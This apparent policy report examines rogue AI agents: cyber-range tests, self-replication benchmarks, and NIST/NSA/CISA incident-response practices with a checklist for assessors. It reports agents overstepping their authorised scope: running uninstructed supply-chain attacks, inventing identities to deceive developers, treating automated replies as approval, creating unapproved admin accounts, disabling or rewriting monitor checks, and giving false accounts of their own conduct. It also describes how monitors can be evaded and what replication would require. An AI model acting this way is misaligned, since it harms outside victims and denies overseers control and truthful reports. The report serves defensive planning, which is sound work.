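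OpenAI says that in its own evaluations GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. One of the company's simulations used more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. But even if an agent seriously overstepped its limits in only one task out of 10,000, a company running 54,000 tasks would have about five incidents. Any organisation that runs agents on a large scale should assume that level 1 will happen to it.

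### Level 2: an agent attacks outsiders

At this level skill matters more, because the agent usually has to get past somebody else's defences. AISI measures this skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

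In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10. However, the models started inside a network that nobody was defending, and they were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access.

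AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that were not cut short by a technical fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

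Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attack of that length fits into a weekend, when the intruders at Hugging Face did much of their work.

Zero Energy was still easier to break into than a well-run company. It had automatic protection software, but no security team or anything else that would respond to an intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of Windows' built-in protections. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies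 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Another set of tests, on real systems, gives a less lopsided result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the testing firm Irregular with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large jump in one generation, but the model still failed more than 60% of the challenges.

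In all these tests, people had told the model to attack. AISI came closer to measuring uninstructed attacks in a simulation published in September. It gave models a security test with a limited set of targets and watched whether they went beyond those targets. Some carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software so that it harms the people who install it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

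Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. This matters for operators because a company that leaves agents running overnight with standing approval gives them much the same answer.

The 29.2% figure is not a forecast for ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it names the models' awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. A model that realises it is in a simulation may attack more freely, or it may behave better because it suspects a test. Some of the rise since GPT-5.5 may also reflect greater skill, because a model must be able to complete the attack as well as willing to start it.

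This result and OpenAI's finding that Astra respects its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol does can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A model may overstep less often in everyday coding and still do more damage in a hacking exercise without filters. A hospital that uses an agent for paperwork should give more weight to OpenAI's result, and a laboratory that tests unreleased models should give more to AISI's.

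### Level 3: copies run on other people's computers

To spread, an AI needs a copy of its model weights, computers powerful enough to run them, and money or stolen access to keep those computers running. It also has to stay unnoticed by the computers' owners.

To escape, a closed model would first have to get its weights past its developer's security, but an open-weight model's weights are already public. AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. One long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

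Computing power is a more serious obstacle. A traditional computer worm is small enough to run on almost any machine, but the largest AI models need expensive servers with several specialised processors. Someone usually monitors these servers closely. An agent could instead copy only the program that directs it and keep sending requests to the model on the developer's servers. But the developer could still cut off every copy, so the attack would remain at level 2.

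AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the skills involved, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. It runs the tasks in a sealed environment, with imitations of the outside services where possible. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. AISI reports that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and keeping access to them.

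RepliBench tests these skills separately, not in sequence. AISI explains that a model that fails the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all still might not manage it. For example, if spreading takes four independent stages and a model has a 60% chance at each, its chance of getting through all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. (AISI's 60% is an average over tasks, so this is only an illustration.) At 90% per stage it would be 66%, so moderate progress on the weakest stages could quickly raise the overall chance. Using many agents would also raise it. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would have a 75% chance of at least one success, although each failure might alert somebody.

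AISI judged in its report that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It based this on results from 2025, which predate the models that solved the 32-step range or Zero Energy.

These tests provide less evidence about going unnoticed than about any other requirement, and level 3 depends on it most. The Medicare breach stayed hidden for months, but the agent was in the system only briefly, so the case doesn't show that a long-running copy could stay hidden. Such a copy would use electricity and processor time every day, and the computer's owner may eventually notice and look into it.

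### Level 4: many copies disrupt essential services

At this level the copies also have to survive attempts to remove them. As with an infectious disease, their number grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody deletes it. None of the tests described here measures this, because it depends as much on how fast people remove the copies as on what the AI can do.

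The copies would also need to be able to disrupt services such as power or water, which often run on operational technology (computers that control machinery). AISI tests this ability on a range called "Cooling Tower". Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, the newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Like "The Last Ones", "Cooling Tower" had no defenders.

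The message board that OpenAI's agents shared during the Hugging Face attack shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission. But OpenAI was paying for the computers those agents ran on, so they did not need to earn money to keep running. AISI describes a catastrophic loss of control as hypothetical and uncertain, but says many experts take it seriously.

### The dispute over levels 3 and 4

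One argument for planning for these levels now is the speed of change. Less than eight months passed between the first success on an undefended practice network and a perfect record on a hardened one. AISI also estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test can no longer measure that model's limit. AISI adds that the models can probably do more than its results on Zero Energy show.

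Open-weight models make the argument more urgent. If they stay four to seven months behind closed models, one that matches GPT-6 Astra at hacking will be free to download between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that past gaps don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and governments need longer than a few months to pass laws or agree with hosting companies on what to do. On this view, a government that waits for the first real case at level 3 will start too late.

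Sceptics reply that the most alarming results come from tests without the defences that would normally stop an attack. AISI's testers removed the models' filters and included no security team. In the AISI tests where agents attacked real targets, the testers had also given the agents internet access, and Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising". A spreading AI would also have to do more than break into a network, and the tests don't require it to hide.

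The sceptics' strongest argument concerns misuse. A criminal with a capable model already has a motive, chooses the victim and can try again if an attack fails. He doesn't need the model to copy itself or develop unexpected behaviour. Every improvement in the model's hacking ability helps him immediately, while a rogue attack at level 3 also requires a model to act against its operator's wishes for a long time. If a government spends money on hunting runaway copies, it has less to spend on replacing the old systems that criminals break into every week.

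The sceptics are probably right that ordinary misuse will do more harm in the near future. Their objection to tests without safeguards is weaker, because it applies mainly to products the public can buy. Developers often remove the safeguards inside their own laboratories, where the Hugging Face attack began. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI made this point after its own incident, warning of agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting". A test without safeguards is fairly realistic for these agents.

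The missing security team is a better objection, but it also depends on the victim, because many small organisations have nobody monitoring their systems at night. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company has to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model.

### How to choose

A planner can compare scenarios by multiplying together the chance that the attack happens in a given year, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that preparation would prevent. The result is roughly what the preparation is worth per year. People often forget the share that preparation would prevent, but it can reverse the ranking, because planning for a terrible scenario is a poor use of the budget if no plan could reduce the harm.

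The table works this through for a government that is considering levels 2 and 3. All the figures are invented.

| | Level 2: an agent breaks into a government department | Level 3: copies spread on computers across the country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one year | 30% | 1% |
| Harm if it happens | £2 million | £500 million |
| Share of the harm that preparation would prevent | 50% | 10% |
| Value of preparing, per year | £300,000 | £500,000 |

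With these numbers, both kinds of preparation look worthwhile, and preparing for the unlikely scenario looks more valuable. But the 1% chance assigned to that scenario is a guess. If the true chance is 0.1%, preparing for level 3 is worth only £50,000 a year.

It is often easier to ask how high the chance would have to be to justify a plan than to forecast it. If a plan for level 3 costs £200,000 a year, it pays for itself once the chance is above 0.4%, or one in 250. Officials who can't agree on a forecast may still agree on whether the chance is above that threshold. The plan could also be quite cheap, since a list of people to call and a rehearsal with hosting companies cost far less than new equipment.

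The calculation should also include misuse, because better logs, tested backups and faster repairs help against a human intruder as much as against an agent. If criminals have a 50% chance of causing a break-in of the same size, and the same preparation would again prevent half the harm, the level 2 measures are worth another £500,000 a year, or £800,000 in total. These are called no-regret measures because they are worth taking whoever or whatever is behind an attack. A planner who thinks the danger from rogue AI is exaggerated should still buy them first. The dispute over that danger is about the smaller sum for measures that only a spreading AI would require.

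The choice of scenarios also depends on who is preparing. A hospital can't remove copies from a foreign server, so planning to do so would prevent none of the harm. It can prepare to treat patients for a week without its network, which would help at level 4 and in any long power cut. Hosting companies and national governments could find and remove the copies, so planning for level 3 falls mainly to them. They should also give rare disasters more weight than the multiplication does, because many quiet years don't make up for one that ruins a country.

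These estimates will not stay valid for long. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy proved wrong before the year was over, so planners should revisit the estimates whenever a major test result appears instead of waiting for an annual review.

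## Detecting and stopping an agent on its operator's own systems

At level 1, the operator controls the logs, the accounts and the off switch, so it can end an incident without waiting for anyone else. It can also stop a level 2 attack at its source. Officials have therefore written their most detailed guidance for operators. NIST, the NSA and CISA introduced the term "control incident" in this guidance, which the NSA lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*.

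According to The Vanguard USA, NIST describes the guidance as voluntary help for companies at the frontier of AI development, and CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The ten practices follow the five stages of incident response. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that the practices contain no fundamentally new methods of defence and that no stage takes priority over the others. Most of the measures are familiar from ordinary computer security, but the suspect is unusual because the operator started the agent and gave it a working account.

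### Preparation

For technical controls (Practice 1), the agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, running it on machines that the operator discards afterwards, and letting it reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. The National Law Review quotes the agencies as saying that operators should design these controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies also want operators to pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run an unmonitored model, since either could turn a level 1 incident into a level 3 one.

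A diagram of these controls, which most operators can produce, shows only what somebody meant to build. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner, which could have happened even if everyone's paperwork was in order. An operator has better evidence if someone has recently tried to reach an outside address from inside the agent's environment and failed, and if the operator repeats the test whenever the set-up changes.

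Controls on access also depend on knowing which accounts exist. Agents work through service accounts, software keys and access tokens, which specialists call non-human identities. In slides for NIST's workshop in May 2026, Amazon Web Services (2026) warned that AI systems create such identities that never appear in the inventories responders use. After a break-in, responders can't tell how far the agent could have reached or what to revoke. The agents had created the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI removed in July, so a register of accounts approved by staff would have missed all of them. The operator therefore has to compare its register with the accounts that actually exist.

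In Practice 2, which is about people, the agencies recommend scoring incidents by severity, holding drills, hiring independent auditors and keeping a channel open for reports from outside. Before a training run, a test or a release, the operator should assess the risk in writing and go ahead only if senior leaders are satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves work but means it can stay in use after a change to the model, tools or task it described.

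Drills take little time or money to run. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play to the workshop in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An exercise like this quickly shows whether people know whom to call, but it doesn't test the off switch, so the operator should also have someone stop a real but harmless agent and record how many minutes it takes.

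The channel for outside reports matters because in several of the 2026 cases the victim was the first to notice the attack. A victim that traces an attack to an AI company needs to reach someone there who can stop the agent, even at night or on a weekend. An assessor can test the channel by sending a message on a Saturday night.

### Detection

Under Practice 3, the operator first defines what each agent may do, because it can't detect violations of limits it hasn't set. It then monitors the model's reasoning and output, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the computer it runs on and the network. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password file. No legitimate task requires touching a canary, so an alarm from one is unlikely to be false.

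Participants at the workshop found that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent, according to ExecutiveGov. They wanted operators to record the model's intermediate reasoning too. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* explains that standard alerts respond to volume, speed or known patterns of attack, so they can miss an agent that exceeds its task without doing anything unusual by those measures. The article recommends feeding the agents' records into the security tools that staff already use, because a separate monitoring system for agents tends to become "a second console nobody watches".

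More monitoring brings more false alarms. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The company's research found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged one command in a thousand would give staff about 46 false alarms a day to investigate.

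The same article cites a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. Suppose a monitor caught all six but also wrongly flagged one evaluation in a thousand. It would produce about 147 alerts, 4% of them real. A second, independent check that cleared 95% of the false alarms would leave seven of them. If it also wrongly cleared a tenth of the real incidents, between five and six of those would remain, so over 40% of the remaining alerts would be real. That would be workable for a person on night duty, but one real incident in ten would go unseen.

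There is no recognised standard for which trade-off an operator should accept. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after release, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, tested methods and common vocabulary as still nascent. The agencies' list also leaves out records of accounts and access tokens, as TechRadar's contributor points out. Those records are useful because the system that receives a request writes them, rather than the agent that makes it.

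Under Practice 4, agents should have no access to monitors or logs, and operators should have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find their weaknesses. The agencies add that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. This can happen because the monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's text, and text can contain instructions.

OpenAI's two incidents in October show how a monitor can fail while appearing to work. In one, an agent switched off the monitor's warnings but the monitor kept recording, so a check that it was running would have passed. In the other, an agent rewrote the check. The remedy is to test the whole process from a place the agents can't reach, by carrying out a harmless forbidden action and seeing whether a named person receives the warning.

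A monitor that read the model's written reasoning could have exposed two of the June incidents. But that reasoning may not match what determines the model's actions, and the next model's may be less informative. Operators should therefore retest this kind of monitoring for every new model. They should also check an agent's account of its own conduct against other records, since the main agent in the 6 October incident gave a false explanation.

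### Evidence and containment

Under Practice 5, the operator should keep any model weights, intermediate versions saved during training, test environments and logs that the investigation will need as evidence. The logs should include actions that the controls refused. These records are easy to discard because the refused actions did no harm, but they show what the agent was trying to do and are the main record of near-misses.

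SC Media lists what investigators need to reconstruct an agent's conduct:

- the instructions and other text it received
- the tools it could use
- its actions and the decisions behind them
- who had delegated which powers to it
- its output and where that output went
- a snapshot of its settings

The record of delegation is the least familiar of these, yet in both October incidents a subordinate agent did the damage.

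Investigators need the original logs as well as the model. Workshop participants told NIST that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 50, investigators who repeat the task ten times have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98^10). Without the logs, they could easily conclude that the first report was a mistake.

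The agencies want those logs to be time-stamped and tamper-resistant. They also want humans to verify the main facts, and models from outside the agent's family to cross-check them. A related model could share the agent's blind spots.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. TechRadar's contributor gives 90 days as a typical period, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach only about a week before 90-day records of it would have expired. Google took roughly four months to confirm Gemini's break-ins, and by then a company with 90-day logs could have lost the evidence. Keeping records for a year would have covered every incident that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. But these records can contain customers' data and private messages, and MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between investigation and privacy. The National Law Review advises companies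 to reconcile their record-keeping practices with their privacy and retention rules before an incident, because they will have no time during one.

In Practice 6, which covers shutdown, the agencies recommend that operators automatically stop the affected agent and pause similar ones, and that they set rules in advance for when controls fail or monitors break down or show signs of tampering. Responders then revoke the credentials the agent used, rebuild the systems it compromised, and remove hidden channels and anything that would let it back in.

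Security teams usually contain a break-in by disconnecting the affected computer. This may do little to stop an agent, because it may also have been working in cloud storage, a code repository and a payment service. A task it scheduled in one of those could run after its own program has ended. Workshop participants proposed containing an agent by cutting off its access to everything it is authorised to use.

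Responders can cancel only the credentials they control. According to Lebanon24, the company OpenCode told some users of its hosted service in October that their keys for other AI providers had leaked. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. The cause was a leak, not a rogue agent, but in either case only the provider that issued a key can cancel it.

According to the iXBT article, the operator must also find the root cause at this stage, not just fix the weakness the agent used. In early July, OpenAI's staff fixed only the weakness, and the agents were back on the internet within days.

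### Who has the authority to stop a run

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July averaged almost three actions a minute. They could have taken about 160 more in an hour spent finding a manager and holding a call. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, likewise says that a company's internal agent may already have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates.

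The agencies recommend stopping agents automatically and requiring senior leaders to approve any restart. It follows that software or the most junior person on call should be able to stop an agent and others like it without asking anyone, while only senior leaders should be able to restart them, because stopping a safe agent does less harm than letting a dangerous one run.

The difference can be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping a test for no good reason wastes $20,000 of work, and that letting a real incident continue for an hour does $2 million of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever an alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. The poor monitor described above passes that threshold, because 4% of its alerts are real. Stopping for all 147 of its alerts would cost about $2.9 million and prevent $12 million of damage.

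Researchers whose tests are stopped several times a week by false alarms will ask for exemptions or quietly raise the threshold at which an alert counts. Reducing false alarms therefore helps protect the off switch, as does separating the person on call from the project. A responder whose manager is waiting for the results has a reason to hesitate before stopping a test, so an assessor should find out who that manager is. Nothing published shows that OpenAI's on-call staff were under pressure when they let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

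Larger stops take longer, as OpenAI's ten-day search for running versions of its models showed in July. The search was probably slow because each wider stop interrupted more people's work than the one before, and because OpenAI had no list of where every version was running. Preparing such a list in advance is much easier than reducing the interruptions.

In OpenAI's review of its old records, spending was around $70 a day for each processor. At that rate, stopping a training run on 100,000 processors would leave roughly $7 million of computing power idle every day, although the company could use some of it for other work. Nobody will give a junior responder sole authority to stop a run for a week at that cost. A reasonable compromise is to let the responder pause the run for a few hours, since a well-managed run saves its progress regularly and can continue from the last save. An executive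 then decides whether to extend the pause, and names a deputy to decide when the executive is asleep.

At a company that uses agents in its daily business, the obstacle to stopping one is more often that the company depends on its work. SC Media's *Preparing for AI-enabled incidents* says that business leaders may have to decide whether an important system can keep running, and that they need to know beforehand who has the authority. Amazon Web Services calls such advance agreements containment decision frameworks. If a hospital's agent books operating theatres, the person who stops it has to know how the hospital will book them by hand. Without that plan, someone with the authority to stop the agent may be afraid to do so.

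### Recovery

Practice 7 covers the restart. The agencies recommend rebuilding from versions of the model, harness and tools that the operator has verified, and then checking that the monitors, logs, network limits and off switch all work. The operator should also replay the record of the incident to see whether the stronger controls would have caught it. Finally, someone should write down the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

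A successful replay shows only that the controls would catch the same sequence of actions again. An agent with the same task may take a different route, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so testers should at least vary the sequence. An assessor can learn more from the written decision by checking who signed it and whether anything changed besides the weakness the agent had used.

The agencies add a rule for incidents during training, which they call "training-safe recovery". If a model loses reward only when a monitor catches it misbehaving, it can increase its reward by behaving well or by becoming harder to catch, and the monitor's records look the same in both cases. The operator should therefore recover in a way that neither reinforces the conduct behind the incident nor makes later misconduct harder to detect. In practice, this means deciding deliberately whether the records of an incident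 go back into training, documenting that decision, and keeping some checks that play no part in the model's rewards.

### Reporting

Under Practice 8, operators should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with the affected security teams. Under Practice 9, operators should first meet their legal duties and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it entered. Practice 10 is publication, "where appropriate" and as early as feasible.

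*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a NIST workshop presentation, distinguishes incident reporting, which is formal notice to an authority about a qualifying incident, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. A company that only reports incidents will keep most of its near-misses to itself, since few would qualify.

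"Where appropriate" lets the operator decide for itself what is appropriate, and good intentions are hardest to verify in advance at this stage. The best evidence is the operator's history. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and that delay is better evidence of its readiness at that time than any written policy. A company without such a history can at least produce a draft notice and up-to-date contacts.

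### NIST's planned revision

The ten practices are a stopgap compared with the larger job of revising SP 800-61, NIST's general guidance on incident response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current version and replaced one from August 2012. It covers how organisations can make incident response part of their wider management of cyber risk (NIST, 2025).

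The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed responses to a NIST consultation on AI agents and found that both Anthropic and Microsoft had objected to the existing federal definitions of an incident, which do not cover an authorised agent that causes harm. *AI Incident Management*, a workshop presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026), includes one definition that applies to systems put in jeopardy "without lawful authority". An agent using the account its operator gave it arguably has that authority.

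Raunak and Cihon, who work at NIST, proposed separating attacks on an AI system from harm that the system itself causes through misuse or malfunction. The two parts NIST is considering for the revision follow this division. The slides list prompt injection as an attack on AI, so responders would find guidance on hijacked agents in Part A and on rogue agents in Part B. During the first hour, responders often won't know which kind they are dealing with, so the revision will be much more useful if both parts begin with the same steps.

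NIST also plans to examine its guidance on logs and on sharing information, set up a standing community on AI incidents, and use exercises to find further gaps. MeriTalk reports no deadlines for any of this. The previous revision took more than 12 years to appear, though NIST and its partners published the ten practices only five months after the workshop. Robert Saul, who manages incident response for customers at Amazon Web Services, wrote in the workshop programme (NIST, 2026) that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their incident response plans.

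### Whom the guidance leaves out

The main criticism is that the practices are voluntary and written for companies that train and test agents, while other people suffer the attacks. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent when attacked.

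The agencies have a reasonable answer to part of this. A handful of companies run the most capable unreleased agents, and one good off switch at a developer protects every potential victim at once. Otherwise, thousands of hospitals, ministries and small firms would have to withstand agents that have already beaten hardened test networks. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST hopes the practices will strengthen public confidence in AI development, and later phases of its work may deal further with agents.

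The text is voluntary, which is harder to defend. A developer that pauses a large run bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whose systems its agents would otherwise have entered. Voluntary standards work worst under these conditions. The agencies recommend outside auditors, but the developer chooses and pays them. Courts and insurers may eventually add some pressure, as the National Law Review expects, but only after someone has suffered a loss.

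The agencies say the practices "may also apply" to companies that only use agents. A bank or a hospital could follow the advice on limited access, short-lived credentials, drills and off switches almost unchanged. Porter expects at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions to come from breaches of companies' own policies and misguided AI behaviour, not from malicious attacks. CISA and its partners have published a separate guide for these companies. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* reports that the guide advises against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems and recommends starting with low-risk tasks.

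The advice on evidence is harder to apply when the operator rents the agent. A bank that does so can't preserve the model weights and may never see the model's reasoning, because the supplier holds both. The bank does hold the logs of its own databases, cloud accounts and login system, which show what the agent did there. Its access to other evidence depends on its contract with the supplier. Workshop participants recommended clauses on audit rights, notice of incidents and the preservation of evidence, which a large customer can insist on more easily before signing than after a breach. The bank should also run its own replay before switching an agent back on, even if the supplier says the problem is fixed.

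### A checklist for an assessor

Each item calls for a demonstration or a dated record, because an operator can write a policy without being able to carry it out.

1. Name one agent and ask for every credential it can use. Time the answer, then compare it with the accounts that exist.
2. Have someone try to reach an unapproved address from inside the agent's environment.
3. Set off a canary at night and note when a person responds.
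4. Switch off the monitor of a harmless test agent. The agent should stop, and someone should receive a warning.
5. Ask the person on call to stop a running test agent without seeking permission. Find out who manages that person.
6. Ask for a list of every place where one particular model is running.
7. Choose a run from six months ago and have staff reconstruct what the agent did, what the controls refused and who delegated the work.
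8. Read the latest decision to restart after an incident. Look for the signature, the remaining risk and any change to the agent or its task.
9. Count the days between the operator's discovery of its last incident and its notice to the victim. If it reports no incidents, ask how it searched for them.

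## Recognising an AI attack from outside and deciding who is behind it

A hospital or ministry that suspects an attack has to work out from the traces in its own systems whether it is being attacked, whether an AI is carrying out the attack, and whether a person told the AI to do it. Unlike the AI's operator, it can't look up the instructions the AI was given. The traces therefore help least with the last question, although the answer may matter most to a government's response.

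### Telling an attack from an accident

In November 2026 the US government had to decide in public whether the country was under attack. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all flights for nearly five hours. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had outages on 16 November.

On the day of the grounding, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he had no evidence of a cyberattack or rogue AI but was "not ruling out anything", according to Sunnucks's *‘We’re still looking at everything’*. Three days later he said he was 98% certain there was no cyberattack. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports his reasons were that nobody had claimed responsibility and officials saw no suspicious traffic or "footprints" going in or out. Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA,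 bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026) reports that on 18 November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials saw no "indicia" of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. He was fairly confident because they had looked for such signs in the past.

Most of these reasons are stronger evidence against an attack by people than against a rogue one. An agent that strays from its task has no reason to announce itself, so the missing claim of responsibility isn't evidence against a rogue attack. Experience with state attacks is also of limited help with a kind of event that hardly anyone had seen before 2026. The missing traffic is better evidence, because an intruding agent has to connect from somewhere. But the agent in Australia's Medicare portal also produced traffic, which went unnoticed for months.

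The best evidence for an accident was a physical cause. Investigators of the FAA failure focused on a router that a contractor had installed in Arkansas, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). Installing it overloaded a communications system with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and investigators had not yet established why. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, some experts found the official account plausible, while Vasant Dhar of New York University complained that "no one has fully explained anything".

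Nothing published about these outages points to a rogue AI attack. Mullin repeated an unnamed expert's theory that AI programs were rewriting code in ways that overwhelmed older systems, but he offered no technical evidence. Even if the theory were right, it would describe a maintenance fault rather than an intrusion. Officials who face a similar week of outages should give more weight to a cause engineers have found than to a list of signs nobody has seen.

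### Signs that an AI is at work

Hugging Face concluded within days that its intruder was an AI. It had recorded many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived computing environments. It also guessed that the software steering the agents came from security research, which was a good guess, since the agents were taking a security test.

Hugging Face was further from the truth about who was responsible. In its notice of 16 July, it considered two possible sources: a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed, and an open-weight model that had no restrictions. Both suggest a person with bad intentions. The notice did not mention a developer's test that had got out of control. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack.

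The speed and volume of an attack don't show whether it comes from a rogue agent or a person using an AI tool. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and decided when to take data out. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work "at physically impossible request rates", according to Anthropic, as quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. It also made up findings and credentials that did not work. A victim who saw this speed and these mistakes could reasonably conclude that an AI was carrying out the attack, but not that it was acting without human direction.

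Some specialists doubt that the AI did so much of the work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University considers the claims plausible but probably overstated, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Tim Mitchell of the security firm Sophos says in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that the methods were familiar but defenders had less time to spot them. If the sceptics are right, people steered this campaign closely and it still ran at machine speed, which makes speed an even poorer guide to whether an AI is acting on its own.

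Silence from the intruder is a weak sign too. A ransomware gang has to get in touch to be paid, but spies try to go unnoticed, and a state that wants access for a future war may say nothing for years. The victim can learn more from what the intruder takes. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and the one in Australia was looking for statistics on medical spending, neither of which would bring a thief much money. Even this clue is easier to interpret afterwards, since a rival AI company might also have wanted the test data.

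An attacker can fake most of these signs. Joe Saunders, who runs RunSafe Security, says in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that convincingly imitating another group used to take a lot of expertise, and that AI makes it easier to copy a group's language and choice of infrastructure. A state that fears retaliation now has a reason to make its attack look like a runaway agent. Signs of deception do not prove a person is involved either, because Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its agents' logs.

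### Which records other organisations hold

Attribution means establishing who or what is behind an attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with AI-initiated cyber operations between states, breaks it into three findings: whose system acted, who deployed it and who gave the command. Proving one does not prove the others. In a rogue AI attack nobody gave the command, but the victim cannot prove this from its own logs. Someone has to read the agent's instructions to establish it, and another organisation usually holds them.

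| Record | Who holds it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, commands and stolen credentials | The victim | What the intruder did, and when |
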